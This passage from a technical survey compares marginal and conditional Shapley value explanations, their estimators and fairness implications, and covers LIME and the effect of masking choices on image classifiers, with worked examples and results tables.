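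On real data, where the true distribution is unknown, the best method was often a separate regression of the same type as the model being explained. The table gives scores from this comparison for three datasets. The last row comes from a follow-up, *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026), which used the same data and models. Lower scores are better, and the scales differ between columns.

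| Estimator | Abalone, 7 features | Red wine, 11 features | Census, 14 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal replacement | 8.68 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| Weighting similar rows | 1.54 | 0.088 | not applicable |
| Normal distribution | 1.35 | 0.118 | not applicable |
| Gaussian copula | 1.22 | 0.107 | not applicable |
| Variational autoencoder | 1.18 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Separate regressions of the model's type | 1.17 | 0.071 | 0.026 |
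| Surrogate network, Frye and colleagues' design | 1.24 | 0.170 | 0.085 |
| Surrogate network, Olsen and colleagues' design | 1.17 | 0.130 | 0.045 |
| TabPFN, separate regressions, best version | 1.14 | 0.129 | 0.029 |

Every conditional estimator in the table was far better than marginal replacement on the abalone data, where the average correlation between features is 0.89. The choice of estimator mattered more on the other datasets. On the wine and census data, the surrogate design of Frye and colleagues scored worse than marginal replacement, although it had done better in Frye and colleagues' own census experiment. Olsen and colleagues' test differed from that experiment in that it explained a different type of model, gave every coalition equal weight, and did not tune the networks on the real datasets. The best possible surrogate equals the conditional value function, but a network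 trained in practice can be far from it. Olsen and colleagues' own design gives the network a list of the hidden features instead of marking them with an unusual value, and it scored better on every dataset.

Accurate estimates can also take a lot of computation. For the census model, the separate regressions took 35 days of processor time and the autoencoder took about five and a half days, compared with just over an hour for marginal replacement. Training takes up most of the time for regressions, and the explanations are fast afterwards. In one simulation, a set of regressions trained in under two minutes and explained 250 predictions in half a second. The method that assumed a normal distribution hardly needed training, but it took about nine seconds per prediction because it had to run the model on so many replacements.

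TabPFN makes separate regressions much faster. It is a tabular foundation model, a neural network trained on more than 100 million synthetic datasets. It takes a training set and new inputs together and predicts the new outcomes in one pass, so it needs no further training for each coalition. On the abalone data with all eight features, Olsen and Christensen report that TabPFN scored 3.3% better than the autoencoder, the previous best, and took 4 minutes instead of about 12 hours. The times are not strictly comparable, because TabPFN ran on a graphics processor.

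TabPFN was less accurate for models whose predictions change in steps, such as random forests. Olsen and Christensen describe its scores on the wine and census data as slightly worse than those of tree-based regressions, but the difference was considerable on the wine data, where TabPFN closed only about a fifth of the gap between marginal replacement and the best method.

They also tried a shortcut, giving TabPFN the complete training set once and marking each new input's removed features as missing. This performed badly. On a dataset of diabetes patients, one version scored 0.449, compared with 0.196 for marginal replacement. They suggest this happened because TabPFN's synthetic training data had few examples in which whole columns were missing. So a model that accepts missing values does not necessarily return the conditional expectation when given them.

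### How errors reach the explanation

Off-manifold inputs reappear when an estimated distribution is wrong. Suppose a generator has almost learned that x1 and x2 are always equal, but fills in the wrong value 10% of the time. When x2 is removed from (1, 1), one query in ten goes to (1, 0), where f returns 1 and g returns 4. When x1 is removed, one in ten goes to (0, 1), where f returns 0 and g returns −3. This gives the following Shapley values.

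| Share of wrong replacements | x1 and x2 in f | x1 and x2 in g |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (exact conditional) | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.30 and 0.20 | 0.60 and −0.10 |
| 50% (marginal) | 0.50 and 0 | 2 and −1.5 |

The same generator gives a fairly good explanation of f and a poor one of g, because g behaves more erratically off the manifold. A surrogate would avoid this problem because it learns from the model's outputs on real data, which are identical for f and g, so its errors don't depend on how the models behave off the manifold.

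*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) bounds the error that a wrong distribution can cause in a related score, which divides the variance of a model's output among its features. The error is at most proportional to the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true dependence among the features and the best approximation that the chosen method allows, so it disappears if the method can represent the true dependence. However, the constants are so large that, for a model with outputs between −1 and 1, the bound exceeds the largest possible score once the divergence passes about 0.002. Treating two normal features with a correlation of only 0.07 as independent produces a divergence above that level.

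Gnasso also provides confidence intervals, which existing software for conditional Shapley importance lacks. The intervals need a correction because estimating v(S) from a small number of random replacements makes the squared errors too large on average. The method splits the replacements into two independent halves, calculates an error from each, and multiplies the two errors instead of squaring one. In a simulation with 500 data points and five independent features, which is the easiest case, the 95% intervals contained the true score between 91% and 96% of the time. The intervals account only for sampling noise, and they centre on the wrong value if the assumed form of dependence is wrong.

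### Less precision at the edge of the data

An estimator that is accurate on average can still explain some cases badly. Olsen (2023), in *Precision of Individual Shapley Value Explanations*, examined the errors case by case in a simulation with eight normally distributed features, 1,000 training points and 250 predictions to explain. The cases furthest from the centre of the training data had large errors under every method. Those regions contain few training points from which to learn how the features are related. Methods that assumed the correct distribution had smaller errors but showed the same pattern.

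The efficiency axiom is a simpler explanation for some of the pattern. Under this axiom, predictions far from the average have larger Shapley values, which leaves more room for absolute error. Relative errors can be larger for predictions close to the average. Most methods also identified the truly influential features in the three cases that Olsen shows in detail.

A rough ranking of the features may therefore be good enough even for an unusual case, but Olsen advises anyone who uses the values in further calculations to consider where the case lies in the data. Distance from the average works as a guide only if the data form a single cluster. If they form two clusters, a point halfway between them is close to the average but may have no training data near it.

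## The dispute over marginal and conditional values, and attempts at a middle way

More accurate estimates of conditional Shapley values help only analysts who want conditional values. The paper that introduced SHAP defined its values by conditional replacement and used marginal replacement as a convenient approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal replacement is the correct definition, so trying to improve SHAP by estimating conditional values more accurately is a mistake. Their opponents reply that marginal values depend on the model's output for impossible inputs.

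The two sides disagree about which formulation is standard. In 2026, Olsen and Christensen wrote that the conditional formulation "has become standard", while *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) noted that the most widely used software packages use the marginal one.

### Setting an input by hand

The causal argument starts by distinguishing a real feature, such as a patient's blood pressure, from the number entered into a model. The two are normally equal, but only the entered number affects the model's output. Real blood pressure may cause an illness, result from it, or share a cause with it, but the model uses the number the same way in each case. Janzing and colleagues conclude that a model's inputs are causes of its output, whatever the causal relations among the real features. Removing some features then means setting the others by hand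 and letting the removed ones vary as usual.

In Judea Pearl's theory of causality, do(X_S = x_S) means setting the variables in S to the values x_S, which breaks their links with whatever normally determines them. Observing that X_S = x_S leaves those links intact, so it also gives information about the other variables.

Setting some inputs by hand does not disturb the others, which keep their usual joint distribution. If Y is the model's output, then

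E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)],

and the right-hand side is the marginal value function. The argument also supports KernelSHAP's practice of drawing the missing features together, because an intervention on the kept features leaves the links among the rest intact.

When x1 and x2 are always equal and the model is f = x1, conditional replacement gives x2 a value of 0.25 at (1, 1), although f does not depend on x2. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, turned this objection into an axiom called Dummy. It requires that a feature receive zero if changing it never changes the model's output, whatever values the other features have.

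Shapley's own dummy axiom sounds the same, but it applies to the value function v instead of the model f. Under conditional replacement, adding x2 to the empty set raises v from 0.5 to 1, because x2 reveals x1. So x2 is a dummy in f but not in v, and the conditional values satisfy Shapley's axiom while violating Sundararajan and Najmi's.

Sundararajan and Najmi show that conditional Shapley values can give credit to a feature the model ignores. Their example model returns y² and ignores its other feature, x. Nearly all the data are split evenly between (x, y) = (1, 1) and (1, 2), with a very rare case at (5, 5). The average output is about 2.5, and the output for the rare case is 25. Either feature alone identifies the rare case, so conditional values give each feature half of the difference, about 11.25. The same thing happened with a linear model of diabetes progression fitted to data from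 442 patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but the other seven also received nonzero conditional values. An auditor relying on these values could wrongly conclude that a model uses a protected feature.

The Dummy axiom makes the marginal position precise, but someone who thinks that outputs on impossible inputs are irrelevant has no reason to accept the axiom. It tests a feature by changing that feature while the others stay fixed. When x1 and x2 are always equal, changing either one alone produces an impossible input. The models f(x) = x1 and f(x) = x2 then return the same output on all real data, yet the axiom requires an attribution of zero for x2 in the first and for x1 in the second.

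The numerical tests by Janzing and colleagues have a similar limitation. They used linear models and took the correct contribution of a feature to be its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. On simulated normal data and on smartphone sensor data, marginal values came closer to this standard than conditional values. But the standard is the formula for the marginal Shapley value of a linear model, so the tests measure how far apart the two kinds of value can be and cannot establish which is right.

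### Engineered features and proxies

Kumar and colleagues object to marginal values with their example of an engineered feature, x3 = x1·x2. Almost every spliced input violates this formula. The model has learned little about such inputs, so its outputs for them may not be relevant to its prediction for a real input.

Suppose that x1 and x2 are independent and have mean zero, that x3 is always their product, and that the input is (2, 3, 6). One model returns x3, and another multiplies x1 by x2. The two models give the same output on every input that can occur.

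| Shapley values at (2, 3, 6) | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, model returns x3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Marginal, model returns x1·x2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Conditional, either model | 1 | 1 | 4 |

A defender of marginal values can reply that if the program calculates x3 from the other two, the real inputs are x1 and x2, because nobody enters x3 by hand. Treating the calculation as part of the model makes both models the same function of two independent features, and each feature has a marginal value of 3. Sarpong and Commey note that the causal reading of marginal values assumes that features can be changed independently. The defender's reply doesn't cover pairs such as sex and pregnancy status, which are entered separately but constrain each other.

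Conditional values can also be useful because they credit features the model doesn't use. Kumar and colleagues give the example of redlining, in which lenders refused loans to whole neighbourhoods and so used location as a proxy for race. If a lending model uses only the postcode, marginal values give race zero credit. Conditional values can give race credit because knowing an applicant's race helps to predict the postcode and therefore the model's output. On this view, a feature's influence includes the information it carries about the features the model uses.

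A nonzero conditional value can reveal a proxy, but a value of zero does not rule one out. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) gives the example of a linear model that uses only x1, where the protected feature x2 is the square of x1. The marginal value of x2 is zero because the model does not use it. The conditional value is also zero if x1 is equally likely to be positive or negative. For example, suppose x1 is −2, −1, 1 or 2 equally often and the model returns x1. People with x2 = 4 get predictions of −2 or 2, and people with x2 = 1 get −1 or 1. The average is zero in both groups, so learning x2 doesn't change the expected output, even though only the first group receives extreme predictions.

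A more thorough check uses the explanations of all the features. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes training a second classifier to predict group membership from the Shapley values of the model's decisions. If it does better than chance, the model treats the groups differently, even when their rates of favourable outcomes are equal. In the example, a flexible classifier would succeed because the value for x1 reveals its square, but a linear one would fail.

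### How a duplicate feature changes the shares

Kumar and colleagues also argue against conditional values. Suppose a model uses features A and B, and the dataset gains a feature C that always equals B. The predictions stay the same, but the conditional Shapley values change because the credit is now split among three features.

Write Δ(A, S) for the amount that A adds to v when the features in S are already known. With two features, A joins first in half of the orders, so its value is

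½Δ(A, ∅) + ½Δ(A, B).

With three features, A joins first in only a third of the orders. In the others, B or its copy is already known, so the value becomes

⅓Δ(A, ∅) + ⅔Δ(A, B).

Suppose a model multiplies two independent features, A and B, that each average zero, and the input has A = 2 and B = 3. Knowing only one feature leaves the expected product at zero, so A and B each receive a conditional Shapley value of 3. If C, a copy of B, is added to the data, A receives 4, while B and C receive 1 each. B's value falls by two thirds, and the combined value of B and C is 2, less than the 3 that B received alone.

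A's value changes only if the model contains an interaction or A and B are correlated. If the model adds A and B instead, and they are independent, A contributes the same amount in every order, and B and C split the value B had.

Kumar and colleagues point out that if B is a sensitive feature and C is a harmless-looking feature that matches it perfectly, two fairness audits of the same model can give B different values, depending on whether they include C. Marginal replacement avoids this problem, because a copy that the model ignores gets a value of zero and leaves the other values unchanged. But a retrained model may divide its weight between B and C, which would change the marginal values too.

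An analyst can treat B and C as a single feature, which restores the values of 3 and 3. This requires a rule for how closely related features must be to count as one. Asymmetric Shapley values partly fix the problem by averaging only over orders in which causes join before their effects. If B is known to cause C, C receives zero, but including C can still change the other values. In the example, A receives 4 and B receives 2, because A now joins after B in two of the three permitted orders. Kumar and colleagues regard the method's sensitivity to such prior knowledge as a significant limitation. They conclude that neither marginal nor conditional values are a satisfactory choice, and they advise against Shapley explanations except in narrow settings where the values have a clear interpretation.

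### Whether the purpose settles the choice

Chen and colleagues argue that marginal values are "true to the model", that conditional values are "true to the data", and that an analyst should choose between them according to the purpose. They support this with three studies, and disagree that having two kinds of value is a flaw.

The first used health survey records of 25,535 people in the United States to predict death within five years. The model was linear and used age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI), so the marginal value of BMI was zero. When Chen and colleagues included BMI among the features to be explained, its conditional value was not zero, and the values of the other features became relatively smaller. Kumar and colleagues describe the same effect with an exact copy of a feature instead of a correlated one. Chen and colleagues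 suggest that the effect could help detect when a model depends indirectly on a sensitive feature that its developers left out, though they note that ordinary correlation analysis can also find proxies for such a feature.

The second study concerned applicants who want to know how to improve their chances of getting a loan. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict default, using data from the peer-to-peer lender LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by marginal and by conditional Shapley value. Following each ranking, they changed up to ten features to their average values, one at a time, and recorded how far the predicted log odds of default fell. The marginal ranking produced a much larger fall than the conditional ranking.

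The design of this test favours marginal values. The log odds in a logistic regression are a linear function of the features, so setting a feature to its average lowers them by exactly that feature's marginal value. Ranking features from the largest marginal value to the smallest therefore lowers the log odds as far as possible at every step. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this explains the result. The edited records may also describe applicants who could not exist.

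A real applicant usually can't change one feature without affecting others. For example, someone who takes a better-paid job may also change their savings and monthly repayments. *Rational Shapley Values* (Watson, 2022) cites a proof that advice which ignores causal links is guaranteed to work only if the features to be changed don't affect other features. The loan study shows which entries the model responds to, which isn't always what an applicant needs to know.

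The third study provides stronger evidence because its standard of success did not come from either definition. Chen and colleagues started with measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 genes at random and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso regression, which sets many coefficients to zero, and ranked the genes by their average Shapley values. At each position in the list, the conditional ranking had included more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking, and both did better than chance.

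Lasso tends to pick one gene from a correlated group, and it may pick the wrong one. Marginal values give the other genes no credit, while conditional values spread credit across the whole group, including any genes that have no effect. On these data, spreading the credit did more good than harm.

However, Chen and colleagues obtained a similar improvement when they ranked the genes by marginal values but replaced Lasso with an Elastic Net, which spreads its coefficients across correlated features. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, whereas the conditional calculation took six hours. So even when the goal is to learn about the data, choosing a suitable model may work better than changing the explanation. The simulated response was a simple sum, which suits both regressions, but real drug responses may be more complicated.

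Watson also holds that each kind of value answers a different question, but considers three kinds instead of two. Marginal values suit someone who wants to know what a model has learned, even if that means querying it on unrealistic inputs such as "teenage grandmothers". Conditional values suit someone who does not want to penalise a model for extrapolating badly. The third kind uses the causal relations among the real features, so that setting a patient's BMI can also change the patient's blood pressure. Watson calls these values interventional, though that term usually refers to marginal values. They suit someone planning a treatment or looking for a mechanism, but they require knowledge of the causal relations, which is seldom complete.

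Gnasso also argues that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the analyst's question. If the analyst wants to know which features carry information about the prediction in the population that produced the data, then extrapolation by marginal replacement is a real drawback, not just a modelling convenience.

People who agree that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the purpose can still disagree about which to use. Watson recommends marginal values for an audit of racial bias, reasoning that the auditor is studying the patterns a model has learned. Chen and colleagues suggest conditional values for detecting a model's indirect dependence on a sensitive feature. Both would describe their purpose as an audit for bias, so an auditor has to be more specific, for example by asking whether the model uses the entry for race or whether its outputs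 can be predicted from race.

### An audit with fraud analysts

Researchers can also compare marginal and conditional values by testing whether either helps people make better decisions. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) showed eight kinds of Shapley explanation to 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. The participants reviewed cases from five datasets, one of which contained real financial transactions. For each case they decided whether there was a risk, then rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation. Some cases came with a model score but no explanation. The study collected 3,735 reviews, all with the same screen layout.

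The table gives odds ratios, with standard errors after the ± sign. For accuracy and confidence, a ratio of 1 means no difference from having no explanation. For clarity, it means no difference from the average explanation. The estimates adjust for case difficulty and participant experience.

| Explanation | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, missing features drawn together | 0.76 ± 0.14 | 1.11 ± 0.14 | 1.18 ± 0.14 |
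| Marginal, missing features drawn separately | 1.19 ± 0.23 | 1.20 ± 0.16 | 1.52 ± 0.19 |
| Conditional | 0.99 ± 0.19 | 1.58 ± 0.20 | 1.23 ± 0.14 |
| Fixed baseline of feature averages | 1.05 ± 0.21 | 1.49 ± 0.19 | 1.17 ± 0.14 |

Conditional explanations raised the odds of reporting greater confidence by 58% but left accuracy almost unchanged. None of the eight explanations reliably improved accuracy. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that greater confidence without greater accuracy could lead to automation bias, in which people rely too much on a machine's advice.

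The results don't show that realistic queries caused participants' overconfidence, because a fixed baseline of feature averages, which ignores the relationships between features, raised confidence almost as much. The accuracy estimates are also imprecise. For conditional values, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.4, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

Participants also saw less accurate estimates of the conditional values than of the marginal ones. To produce explanations quickly, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained neural networks to predict the Shapley values. The network for conditional values agreed with a slower reference calculation about the most important feature in 63% of cases, compared with 80% for marginal values. The reference estimated the conditional distributions by giving more weight to similar rows, a method that works less well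 when many features are kept. More accurate conditional values might have affected participants differently.

### Weighting splices by their density

Some researchers have looked for a value function that keeps the causal reading of marginal values but does not depend on impossible inputs. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* proposes joint-baseline values. They start with a fixed baseline r, which supplies the missing features, and multiply the model's output by the probability density p of the spliced input:

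v(S) = f(x_S, r) · p(x_S, r).

If the splice never occurs as an input, p is zero and the model's output there has no effect. In the two-model example with a baseline of (0, 0), v is 0 for every set except the full one, where it is 1 × ½. Each feature therefore receives 0.25 in both f and g.

To estimate the density, an analyst trains a classifier to distinguish real data from noise with a known density q. If the classifier gives an input a probability c of being real, the estimated density is q·c/(1 − c). For a set of photographs, training this classifier took 74 seconds, compared with 2,976 seconds for a surrogate network that estimates conditional values.

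The method comes with a definition of robustness. Suppose that two models f1 and f2 satisfy

|f1(x) − f2(x)| · p(x) ≤ ε

for every input x, so that they can differ a lot only where data are rare. A value function is robust if its outputs for the two models then differ by at most Tε, where T is a fixed number. Joint-baseline values meet this condition with T = 1, because v is the same product of output and density. Conditional values do not meet it, because they divide by the density of the kept features. If the kept values are rare, this means dividing by a very small number, which magnifies the difference.

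*Threading the Needle* proves that joint-baseline values are the only ones that satisfy its axioms. But these axioms apply to the model and the density together. The dummy axiom, for example, requires a value of zero only for a feature that affects neither the model nor the density. As a result, the values explain the product f·p instead of the model. They add up to f(x)·p(x) − f(r)·p(r), which is not generally the difference between two predictions. Even if a model returned 1 for every input, its features would get nonzero values wherever the density at x differed from the density at r.

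*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* gives a more striking counterexample. Let x1 and x2 be independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the model be f = exp(x1²/2). The density is proportional to exp(−x1²/2 − x2²/2), so multiplying it by f cancels the x1 terms and leaves a constant times exp(−x2²/2). The joint-baseline value of x1 is therefore zero at every input, even though the model uses only x1.

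### Discarding splices outside the data

The same paper proposes an alternative called ManifoldShap, which uses the density only to decide which queries to count. The analyst chooses a region Z that contains the input and most of the data. The value function is

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z].

If interventions affect only the model's inputs, as Janzing and colleagues assume, this means drawing splices by marginal replacement, discarding those outside Z, and averaging the model's output over the rest. In practice, a classifier ĝ returns a number close to 1 for inputs inside the region and close to 0 for those outside. The estimate is then

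v(S) ≈ E[f(X)·ĝ(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] / E[ĝ(X) | do(X_S = x_S)].

The region can be all points whose density is above some threshold, or the smallest region containing a given share of the data, such as 99.9%. Apart from training the classifier, the calculation takes about as much work as calculating marginal values.

ManifoldShap also has its own definition of robustness. If two models differ by at most δ everywhere in a region, their value functions should differ by at most Tδ, however much the models differ outside it. ManifoldShap satisfies this with T = 1 for its own region and any larger one, because it uses only model outputs from inside its region. Marginal, conditional and joint-baseline values do not satisfy it for any finite T. Conditional values fail because they average over all real inputs, including the rare ones that a region with 99.9% of the data leaves out, and the definition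 allows the two models to differ there without limit.

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* compares the methods on two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.85. The original model returns x1. The altered model also returns x1 inside a region that contains 99.9% of the data, but returns x1 + 5·x2 outside it. Both have a test error of zero. The table shows how often x2 had a larger Shapley value than x1, in absolute value, among 500 data points.

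| Method | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0% | over 50% |
| Conditional, exact distribution | over 30% | more than ManifoldShap |
| Joint-baseline, averaged over baselines | about 20% | more than ManifoldShap |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | about 10% |

For the original model, the interventional values equal the marginal values. The two may differ for the altered model, because the simulation makes x1 a cause of x2.

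The alteration affected ManifoldShap least, although the unused feature already had a 4% share at the start. If calculated exactly, ManifoldShap's values for points inside the region would not change, because the two models agree there. The rise from 4% to 10% therefore probably comes from errors in estimating the region or the averages.

The figure for conditional values follows from their definition. For the original model, the conditional values are x1 − 0.425·x2 for the first feature and 0.425·x2 for the second. The second is larger in absolute value whenever x1 lies between 0 and 0.85·x2, which happens for about 32% of points. The test counts all of these points as errors, which is fair only if one already accepts the Dummy axiom.

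### How wide to make the region

The results of ManifoldShap depend on how strictly the region excludes unusual inputs. In the two-model example, the region could contain only the two real points. When x2 is removed from (1, 1), marginal replacement then produces (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the method discards (1, 0). Removing x1 also leaves only (1, 1), so v is 1 for every set except the empty one, where it is 0.5. Both features therefore get a Shapley value of 0.25 in both models, as with conditional replacement. This gives x2 half the credit in f, which violates the Dummy axiom.

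A wider region brings back the differences between the models.

| Points in the region | x1 and x2 in f | x1 and x2 in g |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 0) | 0.25 and 0.25 | 1 and −0.5 |
| All four points | 0.5 and 0 | 2 and −1.5 |

With continuous features, the change is gradual. In the simulation, the original model was f = x1, and x1 and x2 had a correlation of 0.85. For the input (1, 1), if only x2 is known, the average output is 0 with marginal replacement and 0.85 with conditional replacement. ManifoldShap draws x1 from its marginal distribution but keeps only values that are plausible alongside x2 = 1, so its average falls between the two.

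| Share of the data inside the region | Value of x1 | Value of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction (marginal) | 1 | 0 |
| 99.9% | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 90% | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 50% | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Conditional values, for comparison | 0.575 | 0.425 |

*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* describes this as a trade-off between robustness and causal accuracy, and leaves the width of the region to the analyst. No width satisfies both sides of the dispute, because a region narrow enough to exclude every doubtful splice gives credit to unused features, while one wide enough to give them almost none includes inputs on which the model has had little training. Analysts using the method should therefore report the width and check whether the feature ranking changes at other reasonable widths.

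Exact relationships between continuous features cause a further difficulty. If x3 = x1·x2, the chance that a randomly drawn x3 equals the product is zero, so allowing only possible inputs would leave no splices to average. The analyst has to allow some error in the product, and every splice that passes the test will still violate the relationship slightly. With many such relationships, few splices will pass every test, and the estimates will be noisy unless the analyst draws a very large number of splices.

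## LIME, and the masking of images and text

ManifoldShap limits an explainer's queries to a region around the data. LIME, one of the most widely used perturbation explainers, instead gives more weight to queries that resemble the case it is explaining. It measures distance only from that case and takes no account of where the other data lie, so a query can be close to a real case and still be unrealistic.

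### How LIME explains a prediction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, or Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It approximates a complicated model near one input with a linear model that has only a few terms:

1. Describe the input as a list of parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a document or the superpixels of a photograph, which are patches of similar adjoining pixels.
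2. Create variants of the input by switching off randomly chosen parts. Switching off a word deletes it, and switching off a superpixel turns it grey.
3. Run the model f on every variant z.
4. Give each variant the weight w(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
5. Fit a linear model h with at most K terms by minimising Σ w(z)·(f(z) − h(z))². A Lasso regression picks the terms, and least squares then sets their coefficients, which are the explanation.

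KernelSHAP follows much the same procedure, with weights that turn the coefficients into Shapley values.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers of book and DVD reviews that used at most ten words for any review, so they knew which words mattered. LIME found over 90% of those words. They also deliberately trained a bad image classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf was in snow and no husky was. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students, 12 of whom suggested that it might be using snow. After the students saw LIME's explanations, 25 suggested this, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from ten to three.

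Photographs with grey patches are unlike anything in the classifier's training data, but querying the classifier on them revealed a real fault, which supports the case for off-manifold queries. The review test was easier because a review with a few words missing is a fairly ordinary input for a classifier that ignores word order.

### Close to the input but far from the data

For tabular data, LIME creates variants by drawing new values for the features. The standard software draws each feature separately, so the variants do not preserve correlations between features. If the patient is a 30-year-old man, a variant that changes only his pregnancy status is among the closest to his original record, so it gets one of the largest weights.

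The table shows the effect in the two-feature data, where x1 always equals x2. It gives the weights for an explanation of the input (1, 1).

| Variant | Occurs in real data | D² | Weight if σ = 1 | Weight if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | yes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | no | 1 | 0.37 | 0.018 |
| (0, 1) | no | 1 | 0.37 | 0.018 |
| (0, 0) | yes | 2 | 0.14 | 0.0003 |

The other real point, (0, 0), is further away than the impossible variants because it changes both features instead of one. Each impossible variant therefore has 2.7 times the weight of (0, 0) when σ is 1, and 55 times when σ is 0.5. Reducing σ makes the explanation more local, but also makes it depend more on impossible inputs relative to the other real point.

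Because g = 4·x1 − 3·x2 is linear, LIME recovers its slopes of 4 and −3 for any σ. For f = x1, it recovers slopes of 1 and 0. Real data determine only the sum of the slopes, which is 1 for both functions, so LIME would give f and g the same explanation if it had only real data points.

Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating an explanation's faithfulness on the same synthetic variants and showing the result to the user. For g the fit is perfect, so the result doesn't show that real data leave the separate slopes undetermined. If the model is not linear, an explanation that fits the variants well may still fit real inputs poorly, because the p/q bound allows a large error on them when few queries are realistic. For example, with ten binary features that are always equal, only one in 512 independently drawn variants would be a possible record.

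The explanation also depends on which variants are randomly drawn. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to this variation because it weights the variants, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argued that users should not overlook the sources of uncertainty in fitting LIME. Sarpong and Commey treat the distribution of variants as one of the assumptions that give an attribution its meaning, and they want studies to report it.

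### Replacements that look like something

No pixel value means "missing", so explainers have replaced the pixels they remove with black, grey, average colours, random colours or blur. *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) lists 26 methods in a table, and only one of them fills in the removed part with a generative model.

Image classifiers can mistake these fills for objects. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out random squares in a photograph of a flatworm. A ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, classified the result as a crossword puzzle, which the pattern of squares resembled. They call such distortions missingness bias.

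They measured it by removing squares of 16 by 16 pixels from 10,000 photographs in ImageNet, a dataset with a thousand classes. When half of each image was blacked out, the ResNet's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. After a quarter of the image was gone, the predictions that changed mostly had little to do with the original ones. Predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant squares were removed first, so the loss of important content cannot be the main cause.

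The bias also affected LIME. Jain and colleagues used LIME to explain the same predictions with eight different fill colours, and compared the most important squares for each of the 28 pairs of colours. The ResNet's explanations agreed with each other barely more than random ones would. Removing the squares that LIME ranked highest changed predictions about as fast as removing random squares.

Masking with average or random colours caused similar problems to masking with black. Blurring caused less bias, but Jain and colleagues could still roughly recognise the subjects of completely blurred photographs.

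A convolutional network slides filters across a grid, so it needs a value for every pixel. A vision transformer cuts the image into squares and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers that includes the square's position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so an analyst can drop some without changing the positions of the others. When Jain and colleagues did this with ViT-S, a transformer of similar size to the ResNet, it kept most of its original predictions even with large parts of the image missing. When a prediction did change, it was usually to a related class.

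The same difference appeared in a more practical test on 21,634 photographs of people. Removing the people changed the ResNet's predictions about other objects more than it changed the transformer's.

Explanations made by dropping tokens don't depend on a fill colour, but they can still be wrong. The transformer was trained only on complete images, so partial images were still outside its training distribution, though it handled them well. Some of its advantage over the ResNet came from its architecture, because it was much less biased even when squares were blacked out instead of dropped.

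That advantage doesn't protect every transformer. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) masked irrelevant parts of a brain scan with black squares, and their vision transformer changed its prediction from "tumor" to "healthy" even though the tumour was still visible.

### Filling the gap with plausible pixels

Generative in-filling is conditional replacement for images, in which a second network uses the visible pixels to generate plausible content for the hidden ones. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) combines it with a search for the smallest region a classifier needs to recognise an image. The paper's method, FIDO, gives each pixel a probability of staying visible. It repeatedly draws masks from these probabilities, fills in the hidden pixels, runs the classifier,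 and adjusts the probabilities to keep the classifier confident with as few visible pixels as possible.

Chang and colleagues also searched for the smallest region whose removal would make the classifier less confident, but this search highlighted more irrelevant pixels. They suspect that this goal is too easy to meet, because many changes to an image can raise the score of one of the other 999 classes.

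The table compares fills on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, and lower scores are better in both columns. Localisation error is the share of images for which a box around the highlighted pixels does not sufficiently match one that people drew around the object. The saliency metric is lower when the box is small and the classifier still recognises its contents when they are enlarged to full size.

| Fill | Localisation error | Saliency metric |
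|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Random colours | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Average of nearby pixels | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| Variational autoencoder | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| CA-GAN, the strongest generator | 57.0% | −0.021 |
| No explanation, just a box in the centre | 46.9% | 0.414 |

CA-GAN had the best saliency score and the worst localisation error. Chang and colleagues reply that an explanation needs to include only the pixels that matter to the classifier, which may be a small part of the object. The central box supports their doubts about localisation, because it uses no information about the classifier and still beats all but one of the fills on that metric. But it also beats every fill except CA-GAN on the saliency metric, so the case for in-filling depends heavily on that one generator.

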